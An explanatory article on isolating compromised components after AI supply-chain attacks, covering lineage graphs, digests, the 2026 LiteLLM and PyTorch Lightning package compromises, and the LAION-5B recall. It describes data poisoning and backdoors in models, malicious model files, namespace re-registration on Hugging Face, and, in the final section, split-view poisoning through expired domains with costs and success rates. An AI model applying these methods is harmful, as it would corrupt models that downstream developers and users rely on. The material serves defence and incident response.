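# Using model lineage and dataset metadata to isolate compromised components after an AI supply-chain attack

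## What has to be isolated after an AI supply-chain attack

AI developers rarely make every part of their products themselves. They download software libraries, datasets and trained models, and in an AI supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these and can reach every product built on it. A component here is anything an AI system is made from or runs on that responders can identify separately, such as a package, dataset, model file or configuration file.

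After discovering the tampering, responders have to work out which of their systems contain the compromised component or were built from it. They usually start by quarantining suspect components, which means blocking them from being downloaded, loaded or served while deciding their status. Quarantining too little leaves a compromised product in service, while quarantining too much shuts down healthy systems and may lead responders to pay for retraining unaffected models. Responders distinguish compromised systems from healthy ones mainly by using records of where components came from and what people built from them.

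### How an AI product is put together

A company that sells a customer-service chatbot writes some of its own code and also installs packages, which are bundles of reusable code that volunteers and companies publish in public registries. Most packages depend on other packages. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together cover the jobs in a working AI system, from collecting data to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 packages directly, and the dependencies of those packages bring the total to 11,508. That total is a minimum, because the researchers followed the dependencies of C and C++ components only one step. The dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves.

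A model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are close to what the developers want. Research groups, companies and volunteers make the datasets used for training by collecting data from the web, writing it by hand or generating it with other models. Only a few organizations train large models from scratch, and the models they produce are called base models. Most other developers download a base model, often from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, and make a derived model from it.

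Developers can derive a new model from an existing one in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialized dataset. An adapter is a small add-on that developers train while the base model stays frozen, and it works properly only with that exact base model. Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. The chatbot company may well end up with a quantized copy that a stranger made of somebody else's fine-tuned model.

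Models also influence other models through training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that reads the public papers, code and documentation of a model release, traces what its developers used, and then repeats the search for each component it finds. Across four well-documented releases, 75–82% of the links led to components from outside the developer's organization. For Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the researchers found 103 links to other models. Only 4 of these involved inherited weights, while 85 involved work on the training data, such as generating or filtering it. A responder who looks only for "fine-tuned from" links would miss nearly all 103.

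### Four kinds of compromise

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, covers risks in data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The four kinds of compromise that matter most for isolation are malicious code in a package, malicious code in a model file, poisoned training data and altered weights. The harm is in a different place in each case, so deleting the component has a different effect.

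Malicious code in a package runs on the machines that install or use it. NCSC NZ describes a 2024 case in which people who installed a published AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware too. Replacing the package with a clean version makes future builds clean, but it doesn't undo what the code has already done. Any passwords the code stole remain compromised, and a model trained on the machine while the code was running may have been altered. For this reason, the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) recommends recording which training software produced which model.

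A model file can also carry malicious code, because some common formats, including Python's pickle, can execute instructions when a program opens the file. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred such models on Hugging Face. The code harms the machine that loads the file, and the model's answers may be normal. Formats that store only weights, such as SafeTensors, prevent this kind of execution, although attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights to be reassembled later.

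Poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The misbehaviour may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Deleting a poisoned dataset does much less than deleting a bad package, because the trained model runs without the dataset and erasing the data leaves the model's weights unchanged. A chatbot may also search a collection of documents while it answers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that operators can update such a collection independently of the model, so removing a bad document takes effect as soon as the search index is up to date.

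An attacker can also edit the weights directly. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a demonstration in which someone made a targeted edit to a popular model so that it spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a legitimate-looking address. Inspecting the original model's training data or code would not have revealed the change. Responders can restore a trusted copy of the original if one exists, but they still have to find any models derived from the altered copy.

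Poisoning and direct editing both leave the harm in the weights, and people cannot read weights to predict what a model will do. Testing covers only a small fraction of possible inputs. Responders therefore depend heavily on records of how each model was made.

### Why a digest identifies a component better than a name

Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who made it and how. Lineage is the chain of parent and child links between components, such as "trained on" or "fine-tuned from". For a dataset, much of this information is in its metadata, a structured description of its version, sources, collection dates, processing steps and files. Many of these records identify a component by name and version number.

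A digest identifies a file more reliably than a name or version label, because whoever controls the name or label can point it to something else. A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, computes from a file's contents, so any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these functions secure because finding two different inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible.

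Attackers did this to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many projects run automatically whenever they build their software. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company's own account, on March 19, 2026 the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of one Trivy component to malicious code. They copied the author names, dates and messages of the original releases onto the replacements. The malicious code ran before the genuine scan, so users saw the output they expected. A project that fetched one of those tags in the morning and again that evening got two different programs under the same version number. Projects that had pinned the component to a full commit hash, in effect a digest of the code and its history, would have kept fetching the original.

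Model names have a similar weakness. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and its name, and when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author name again. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found abandoned author names that Google's Vertex AI service still listed. The team registered one, uploaded a model with hidden code under the old model name, and gained access to the environment where Vertex AI ran it. The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google now scans daily for orphaned models, but the team also found thousands of open-source code repositories that refer to models by names anyone can re-register.

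A dataset's contents can change under the same version number even without an attack. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), an open standard for dataset metadata, recommends keeping the same version number when new data is added to a "live" dataset, one whose contents keep changing. It also recommends omitting digests for files that will change again. This suits people who want fresh data under a stable label, but after an attack, responders need the download date or a saved copy, as well as the version number, to identify the data a model was trained on.

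A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key vouched for a file with a particular digest. It does not prove that the file is safe. NCSC NZ points out that such checks compare a file only with its source, so they miss any tampering before publication. An outsider can sometimes recompile ordinary software from its source code and compare digests, but cannot check a model this way because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. Matching digests therefore show only that two model files are the same, and responders need lineage to find out how the model was produced.

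### Lineage as a graph

Lineage forms a directed graph, with a node for each component and an arrow for each step that made one component from another. The arrows below run from parent to child. Some researchers draw them from child to parent, as in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), a study of model lineage on Hugging Face, but both directions record the same lineage. The graph has no loops, because a component cannot be its own ancestor.

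Suppose base model B is trained on dataset D. A developer fine-tunes B into F, using package P only in that training run, and quantizes F into Q. Someone else merges B with an unrelated model M to make G.

| Parent | Step | Child |
|---|---|---|
| D | training | B |
| B | fine-tuning | F |
| P | software used in the fine-tuning run | F |
| F | quantization | Q |
| B | merging | G |
| M | merging | G |

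A forward trace lists everything built from a component. To run one from D, a responder lists D's children, then their children, and so on until no new names appear. D leads to B, B leads to F and G, and F leads to Q, so the trace returns B, F, G and Q. A forward trace from P returns only F and Q. If P turns out to be malicious, the responder has no reason to withdraw B or G because of P's use in the fine-tuning run.

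A backward trace lists everything a component was built from, which helps when the first sign of trouble is a misbehaving product. From Q it returns F, P, B and D. From G it returns B, M and D, along with whatever went into M. If Q and G show the same strange behaviour, their shared ancestors, B and D, are the first components to check. Either kind of trace identifies only components that may be compromised, and experiments are needed to determine whether harm actually passes along a given link.

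If the person who merged the models had recorded M as a parent of G but forgotten B, the link from B to G would be missing. A forward trace from D would then return only B, F and Q, and G would stay in service with weights that come partly from a model trained on poisoned data. The gap would not be visible in the result, because a missing link looks exactly like a true absence of connection. A backward trace from G would not reveal it either, because it would lead only to M. The number of models missed depends on which link is missing. A trace from D would miss F and Q without the link from B to F, and all four models without the link from D to B.

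Real graphs are far larger, and gaps in them are common. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) started with 83 widely used datasets and expanded to 430, joined by 971 inheritance links. Adhikesaven and colleagues recovered 2,526 datasets and models with 9,112 links between them, in chains up to eight links long. One of these chains ends at SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Its documentation lists FineMath, a mathematics dataset. The makers of FineMath selected web pages with a classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SmolLM3's documentation does not name Llama as a source, so a responder who read only that page would not find the connection.

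The researchers first tried to trace such graphs by hand, but after many hours on a single model, they still had nothing close to complete. They describe their automated results as a lower bound because the system finds only what developers have disclosed. The system also uses language models to find and check links, so some links may be wrong. Even so, missing arrows like the one from B to G seem to be common for public models.

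### What is affected, what can be cleared and what must be rebuilt

Responders have the same three questions to answer in every case.

Responders first have to determine what is affected. Tracing forward from the compromised component gives them an initial list, provided they know exactly which file or version was bad. If the label moved between versions, they also need to know how long it pointed to the bad one.

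They also have to decide what they can clear, which is usually harder because it requires evidence that a connection does not exist. The trace from P clears B only if the records of B's training run list every package that the run used. If nobody kept such a list, B's absence from the trace is very weak evidence that B is unaffected.

What must be rebuilt depends as much on the kind of compromise as on the graph. If P only stole passwords, the team replaces the package and changes the passwords, and F can stay. If P tampered with the weights during fine-tuning, the team can repeat the fine-tuning from B with a clean package and quantize the result. If D contained poisoned examples that affected B, the team has to repair B first, by retraining it on clean data or by removing the effect with a method that needs less computation. It then has to remake F, Q and G from the repaired B, unless tests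 show that the harm did not reach them.

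## LiteLLM in 2026: tracing a malicious package by version and time

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program call more than a hundred language-model services through one interface. Many companies also run it as a proxy, a shared server that forwards requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and stores the keys to those accounts. Attackers published malicious versions in March and October 2026. Both times the code stole passwords and keys, so responders mainly had to find every machine that had run it.

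The March attack grew out of the Trivy compromise. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give their understanding of the cause. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without pinning its version and kept the credentials for publishing releases where every build step could read them. A compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials, and the attackers then uploaded two releases of their own to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

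### How long users were exposed

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the malicious releases as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC on March 24. It reports that the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC might be affected.

PyPI offered the files for an estimated 40 minutes, but any installation made during the five-hour period needs checking. LiteLLM does not explain why that period ends at 16:00, though Dholakia and Jaff report that the team and PyPI had deleted the files by then. The longer period makes sense because an unnecessary check takes a few minutes, while missing a compromised machine leaves the attackers with working keys.

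The longer period was also safer because 40 minutes is probably too short. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, which would mean the files stayed available until about 13:11 UTC. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026), from the company that first reported the malware, gives 46 minutes. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and its download numbers fit the longer time. It counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It also estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute and that 40–50% of installs fetch the newest version. The downloads average about 780 a minute over 152 minutes, which matches those estimates, but would average about 2,600 a minute over 46 minutes, well above the normal rate for all versions together.

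*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a lower count of 46,996 downloads from PyPI's public data, but it covers only the 46 minutes. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the downloads came later, and a team that searched only the first 40 minutes of its records would have missed them.

Some machines could have installed the malicious package after 16:00, because some companies install packages from an internal mirror and build systems often cache downloaded files. A copy saved at noon could have reached another machine that evening, after PyPI had deleted the original. The exact version is therefore better evidence of exposure than the time of installation.

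### How users found the machines that ran it

The simplest check in the notice is the command `pip show litellm`, which reports the version installed now. If it reports 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, the machine is affected. Any other version is weak evidence that the machine is safe, because a bad version may have been installed and later removed. For example, a build server might install 1.82.8 at 11:00, run some tests and then delete the whole environment, as build servers commonly do after each job. If the same job installs 1.82.6 the next morning, `pip show` will report 1.82.6, even though the attackers still have the keys that the server held at 11:00.

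According to FutureSearch, version 1.82.8 included a malicious .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the code could run during the installation itself. InfoQ (2026) reports that the file launched a new Python process, which triggered the same file again, and that the malware was discovered when the multiplying processes crashed the computer of Callum McMahon at FutureSearch. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

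Version 1.82.7 had no such file. FutureSearch found that the malicious code was in the proxy server and ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. The public advisory, which Schaumann (2026) reproduces in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, instead describes code that runs when a program imports any module from the package. Because the two accounts conflict, users who had installed 1.82.7 without using the proxy could not safely assume they were unaffected. LiteLLM told users of either version to replace every credential on the machine.

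Many people who received the package never chose it, because it was installed automatically with agent frameworks and other tools that depend on LiteLLM. FutureSearch analysed the 2,337 packages that depended on it, using the version rules in force at the time of the attack. Of these, 1,671 set no limit on the version, and 283 had rules that excluded the malicious releases. The remaining 380 or so presumably allowed a range that included them, which would account for FutureSearch's figure of 88% exposed. That figure covers only direct dependents, so it leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package. A company that searched its own code for "litellm" would have found few of these cases, so it needed a list of everything the installer had fetched.

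Build logs often contain that list. LiteLLM published two scripts, contributed by a user, that download the logs of an organization's automated jobs on GitHub or GitLab and search them for the two version numbers. They are a sensible way to recover history that nobody kept on purpose, but they can miss affected jobs in three ways:

- By default they cover jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. LiteLLM told users to adjust the period if they ran the scripts on a later day. A team that changed only the date would have missed the last 27 minutes of availability on PyPI's timing.
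- They look for `litellm-1.82.7`, the form that the standard installer, pip, prints when it finishes. The search pattern does not match `litellm==1.82.7`, with two equals signs, which is how another popular installer, uv, reports the same event.
- When a log has expired or access is denied, the scripts skip the job without counting it. A team with no surviving logs would see "No matches found", exactly as an unaffected team would.

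The skipped logs are the most serious of these because, like a missing link in a lineage graph, they give false reassurance. A team relying on the scripts would also have to count how many logs it retrieved.

A lockfile is better evidence because developers create it before anything goes wrong. It lists the exact version and digest of every package a project installs, including indirect dependencies, and the installer can reject any file with a different digest. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which many developers use as a lockfile, is not one because it records names and versions without digests. If a team keeps its lockfile under version control, a responder can look up what the project would have installed at 11:00 on March 24. An entry for 1.82.6 clears the build if the build installed from the lockfile, and a stored log of that build is useful confirmation that it did.

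A lockfile covers only the builds that use it. FutureSearch points out that a library's lockfile doesn't protect people who install the library, because their installer follows the looser version rules published with it. Maintainers who can show that their own machines were safe may therefore still have passed the malware on to their users.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have kept out every malicious LiteLLM release of 2026, because each was on PyPI for less than three hours. Willison notes that pip has offered both lockfiles and cooldowns since version 26.1. But some automatic updating tools skip the cooldown for security updates, so a responder cannot clear a project just because its settings include a cooldown.

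### Clearing the older releases

Once attackers have held a project's publishing credentials, users have reason to doubt its earlier releases too. To check LiteLLM's earlier releases, the team downloaded each published file, computed its SHA-256 digest, and scanned its contents for known signs of the malware, such as the file `litellm_init.pth`. It then compared the contents with the source code in the corresponding Git commit.

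The digest lets users confirm that their file is the one the team examined. The scan can find only malware that resembles known malware. Comparing the contents with the source is the most informative step because it can expose any unexplained addition, including new malware. This comparison suited the March attack well because the attackers had uploaded their packages straight to PyPI without changing the Git repository, so their code had no counterpart there.

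The comparison would have missed malicious code committed to the repository, because the package would have matched its source. LiteLLM therefore had to check the repository too. Dholakia and Jaff report that the team confirmed nobody had pushed malicious code to the main branch and was working with Mandiant, Google's security firm, to verify the codebase. A second firm, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 releases.

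LiteLLM's notice describes an audit of every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on both PyPI and Docker, but the published results cover less. The list of Docker images starts at 1.78.0, while the list of PyPI releases starts at 1.81.3. Someone who had installed version 1.80 from PyPI had the project's general assurance but no listed digest to check their copy against.

A program's dependency records are sometimes enough to show that a compromised package did not affect it. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the package that Mistral provides for calling its AI models. The malware ran only when the package was imported. LiteLLM also calls Mistral's models, but the project could tell users that its code sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs or imports `mistralai`. Anyone who had installed the malicious version in the same environment for their own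 code still had to respond to the compromise.

In March, pinning protected people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image. A Docker image packages a program with nearly everything it needs to run, so users download what the maker has already assembled. LiteLLM says its image fixed the versions of its dependencies in a file and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages, so the malicious uploads could not reach it. Users who built their own images that day with an unpinned `pip install litellm` did not have this protection. Responders therefore could not clear a system just because it ran LiteLLM in Docker. They had to know who had built the image and from what.

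### October: a malicious release with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into published packages. It stopped relying on long-lived PyPI credentials and began signing its Docker images with cosign. Dholakia and Jaff had listed three threats that signing was meant to protect against: releases published with stolen registry credentials, altered files in a registry, and version tags moved after publication. The October attacker instead used the official pipeline, which all three of those attacks bypass.

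*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool ended up in a public repository. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, then stole tokens from two engineers.

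On October 21 the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the release repository's protections and make the pipeline fetch its source code from a different address. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives that address as "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but it had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to speed up releases.

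The pipeline published version 1.107.0 to PyPI and two Docker image registries. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the project's incident report, gives the exposure times for each.

| Registry | Malicious release | Available on October 21 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | version 1.107.0 | 11:39–13:23 |
| Docker Hub | tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest`, `main-stable` | 11:46–14:20 |
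| GitHub Container Registry | the same four tags | 11:46–13:51 |

A single exposure window would have been wrong for at least two of these registries. The tags widened the exposure further, because a server set months before to run `latest` could have received the malicious image on an ordinary restart, even if its operator never chose 1.107.0. Users of the official image, who had been safe in March, were now at risk unless they had pinned an earlier version or a digest. Park also gives the digest of the malicious image, which a responder can search for in deployment records that show only `latest` as the tag.

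Image signing did not help users spot the attack. LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so the recommended signature check would have passed. The signature was genuine, but it could not show that the pipeline had fetched the right source code or distinguish 1.107.0 from earlier good images signed with the same key.

LiteLLM replaced the signing key on October 23 and moved to keyless signing in November. In keyless signing, the build system proves its identity with a short-lived token instead of keeping a permanent key. This makes keys harder to steal, although Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, the system behind keyless signing, that could turn a single stolen token into permanent signing access. But the October attacker had not needed to steal the signing key, and a hijacked pipeline could presumably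 have obtained a keyless signature just as easily.

In March, LiteLLM had cleared old releases by comparing them with their source code. The same comparison would have exposed the malicious October release, 1.107.0, when the signature check failed. Park reports that the official source code for that version on GitHub contained no malicious files, while the published packages contained three extra ones. This comparison is much slower than checking a signature, and very few users are likely to do it for every update.

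An attestation could make the comparison quicker by naming the repository and commit the pipeline built each release from. A program could then reject anything not built from "BerriAI/litellm". This would work only if the pipeline recorded the repository address it actually used and the attacker could not edit the record. The Hacker News reports that the October attacker deleted the pipeline's run records at 11:53, seven minutes after publishing the Docker images. A project relying on such records should copy them, as the pipeline writes them, to a system that its GitHub accounts cannot alter.

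Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The number of infected machines could be quite different, because mirrors and build caches also download packages. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. Anyone who needed a day to determine whether they were exposed was too late to stop that.

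### Mercor: stolen data and altered data

The March attack on LiteLLM also affected Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training examples for AI developers. Mercor confirmed this at the end of the month. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI kept its projects going and looked into whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data.

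Those responses concerned theft, which can reveal a developer's training methods to competitors but does not change its models. But stolen credentials that let an attacker read a supplier's storage may also let them change the data, and a single changed example could poison every model trained on it. Evidence that someone copied the data does not show whether they also changed it. Pausing deliveries keeps out future batches, but the developer would still need to check the data it already has.

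The customer could answer much of the question from delivery records. Suppose a supplier sent one batch of data on March 10 and another on April 2, and the customer computed digests of both on arrival. If the March 10 batch still matches its digest, an attack that began on March 24 cannot have altered it. A match for the April 2 batch shows only that the files haven't changed since delivery, and the attacker could have edited them at the supplier before then. To clear that batch, the customer needs an earlier reference, such as digests that the supplier computed when each specialist submitted their work. The supplier must also have stored those digests where the attacker could not use the stolen credentials to change them.

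Suppliers edit and grade submissions, so many files will differ from the originals for good reasons. To tell corrections from tampering, the supplier would need a history of who made each edit and when. The customer needs to know which batch went into which training run. Otherwise, one doubtful batch makes every model trained since its delivery suspect.

### From a package to a training run

LiteLLM usually handles requests to finished models, although developers may also use it to generate training data. PyTorch Lightning affects a model's weights more directly because it runs the training process. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which confirms that at least one released version contained malicious code. GitLab's vulnerability database (2026), which links to that advisory, identifies versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's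 *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that both appeared on April 30, after somebody took over the publisher's account.

Sonatype describes code that collects developers' credentials and publishes infected versions of packages. NewMaxx (2026), in *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI*, adds that the code ran whenever a program imported `lightning`. It didn't need to touch a model to steal credentials or spread, but it ran inside training programs, where it could have changed the data or the weights, so a careful developer would want to know which runs had loaded it. Sonatype suggests checking that builds use version 2.6.1. That helps with future runs but, like `pip show`, doesn't show which version past runs used.

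A single training run can also use more than one version. Suppose a run starts on April 28 with version 2.6.1. On April 30 a machine fails, and the system resumes training on a new one, which installs the newest release, 2.6.3. The project's notes and the log from the first start still list 2.6.1. To catch the change, the developer has to record the packages actually present on the machine, with their digests, at every start and restart.

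The record should also include the time, the machine, and the digests of the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a run saves during training. A responder could then search for version 2.6.3, find the restart on April 30, and mark every later checkpoint as suspect. The last checkpoint before the restart would be a reasonable place to resume training if its stored copy still matches the digest recorded when the run saved it.

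That last check matters because the malware stole credentials. A forward trace from `lightning` 2.6.3 returns only the runs that loaded it and the models built from them. The keys on those machines may also have given access to storage holding models from unrelated runs, and no "trained on" or "fine-tuned from" link would connect those models to the package. To find them, the team needs a record of which keys each machine held and what each key could change.

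## LAION-5B: withdrawing a dataset after models were trained on it

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The nonprofit LAION published it in 2022 for training image models and withdrew it in December 2023, after researchers found that some links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION's software had collected those links along with everything else it found, so this was a recall over illegal content rather than an attack. But a responder to a poisoned dataset would need the same dataset metadata and model lineage records, and this recall tested them on billions of entries and some very widely used image generators.

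### What Stanford found and how LAION responded

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Tech Policy Press that his team started work around September 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several ways of finding illegal images without looking at them. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Thiel started with links that LAION's classifier had scored as unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft tool computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or re-encodes an image, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which is legally allowed to view such material, confirmed matches. The team then searched the dataset for images similar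 to the confirmed ones.

Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts validated 1,008. Thiel considered this a significant undercount because the lists of known images were incomplete, many links no longer worked, and his team had no access to the images as they were when LAION built the dataset.

LAION (2023) announced the withdrawal on December 19. It took down every copy and derivative it knew of and asked users to delete theirs or remove the suspect links. It also withdrew LAION-400M, an earlier, smaller dataset. LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, too late to act first.

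### Removing 2,236 links without revealing them

On August 30, 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to get abuse images taken offline, had supplied about 16 million digests of known images and links, and Thiel had supplied a further list. LAION compared these with digests it had computed in early 2023 for the images in its dataset, so its staff never had to open a suspect link.

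The comparison identified 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. LAION presents this total as an upper bound that refutes claims of many thousands, but it is an upper bound only on matches with material its partners knew about in July 2024. Exact digests also miss known images that websites have resized, though PhotoDNA could recognize them.

If LAION had deleted only those 2,236 entries, anyone with an old copy could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore removed them along with tens of millions of others. One version omits about 65 million entries that have both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords, and a stricter version omits about 176 million.

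Holders of old copies can use the same comparison to clean them. They download the Re-LAION-5B metadata, find every entry in their copy that is missing from it, and delete those entries and their images. This also works for smaller datasets made from LAION-5B if their makers kept the original links. Only about one in 29,000 of the 65 million missing entries is a suspected abuse link, so the list of differences reveals little about which links those are.

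This protects victims, but it also prevents developers from using the public list to find out whether a model was trained on one of the 2,236 images. Almost any large sample of LAION-5B will contain some of the removed entries, nearly all of which are harmless. After a poisoning attack, responders would usually want an exact list of the bad examples instead, so that they could clear models whose training data contained none of them.

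### Old copies and existing models

LAION could withdraw its own files, but not the copies on other people's machines. 404 Media reported in December 2023 that many copies were circulating publicly, including on Hugging Face. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes the continued use of deprecated datasets as a common problem, even in peer-reviewed papers.

A list of recipients would make a dataset easier to recall. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a dataset of real and faked recordings of people, and a plan to record who receives it so that withdrawal requests can be passed on. The data-use agreement will require recipients to delete the data. LAION relied on a public notice in 2023, but it now asks people for their affiliation before they download Re-LAION-5B, which should make a future recall easier.

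Even people who knew about the recall could not always tell which version of the data they had. On the Hugging Face page of one LAION subset, the user mattmdjaga asked in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* whether LAION had filtered that version for abuse material. LAION replied that it had probably been through an adult-content filter, which did not guarantee that the material was gone. A release date and a list of the filters applied would have answered the question.

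Some exposed datasets do not descend from LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, another huge collection of image links. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because the makers of both drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A responder tracing forward from LAION-5B would not find CommonPool. They would have to trace backward to Common Crawl and then forward again, or compare the two lists of links directly.

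Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still describes completely removing a planted backdoor from a trained model as an unsolved problem. Thiel asked for "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images to be withdrawn. The best known was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the dataset was withdrawn. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

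Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained easy to get. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) ranked the downloads of models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. A model named "stable-diffusion-v1-5" accounted for 2.4% of these downloads, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" for another 1.1%. Both were apparently re-uploads, since Runway's original dated from 2022. In muhammad-mujtaba-ai's post *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, a user advised others to switch to a different copy.

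The re-uploads make lineage harder to follow. Older derived models list Runway's address as their parent, while newer ones may list one of the copies. A responder who searches for only one address will miss models that list another. Digests could identify exact copies of the weights, but not copies that were quantized or converted to another format. Deleting a Hugging Face repository also deletes the model card stored in it, where developers describe the model and its training data. Blocking the weights and leaving the card up with a warning would be safer.

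### One dataset name, different images

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) summarizes how LAION built the dataset. LAION's software collected image links and their captions from Common Crawl, downloaded the images, and used a model to measure how well each image matched its caption. It discarded about 90% of the pairs as poor matches. LAION then published the remaining links and captions without the images, so anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download the images from the original websites, and the images they get depend on when they download them.

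Suppose one entry links to a photograph on a bakery's website, with the caption "fresh sourdough loaf". Lab A downloads the dataset in May 2022 and receives the photograph. The bakery closes and its domain name expires. In January 2023 somebody else buys the name and puts a different picture at the same address. Lab B downloads the dataset that June.

| | Lab A, May 2022 | Lab B, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
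| Dataset name | LAION-5B | LAION-5B |
| Digest of the list of links | `51c8…` | `51c8…` |
| Caption | fresh sourdough loaf | fresh sourdough loaf |
| Image received | the loaf | the new owner's picture |
| Digest of the image | `a40e…` | `d973…` |

Both labs can truthfully report that they trained on LAION-5B, and even the digests of their lists match. If the new picture turns out to be malicious, Lab A can use its download date to rule out having received it, because its download finished before the domain changed hands. Without that date, Lab A would have to examine its stored image, if it still had one. Downloading the entry again would be misleading, because Lab A would now receive the same picture as Lab B. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out more generally that nobody can fully reproduce a LAION dataset once its links begin to fail.

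### Buying expired domains to poison a dataset

An attacker can cause such a change deliberately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content at the same link. The attacker finds expired domains in the published list, buys some, and serves new images from the old addresses. The captions stay fixed, so the attacker chooses links whose captions suit the purpose.

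In 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 0.29% of those in the English part of LAION-5B. Researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To test whether so few images could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it to match images with text. The domains hosting those 1,000 images would have cost $1,000 in total. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. In a second experiment, they made Stable Diffusion's safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts.

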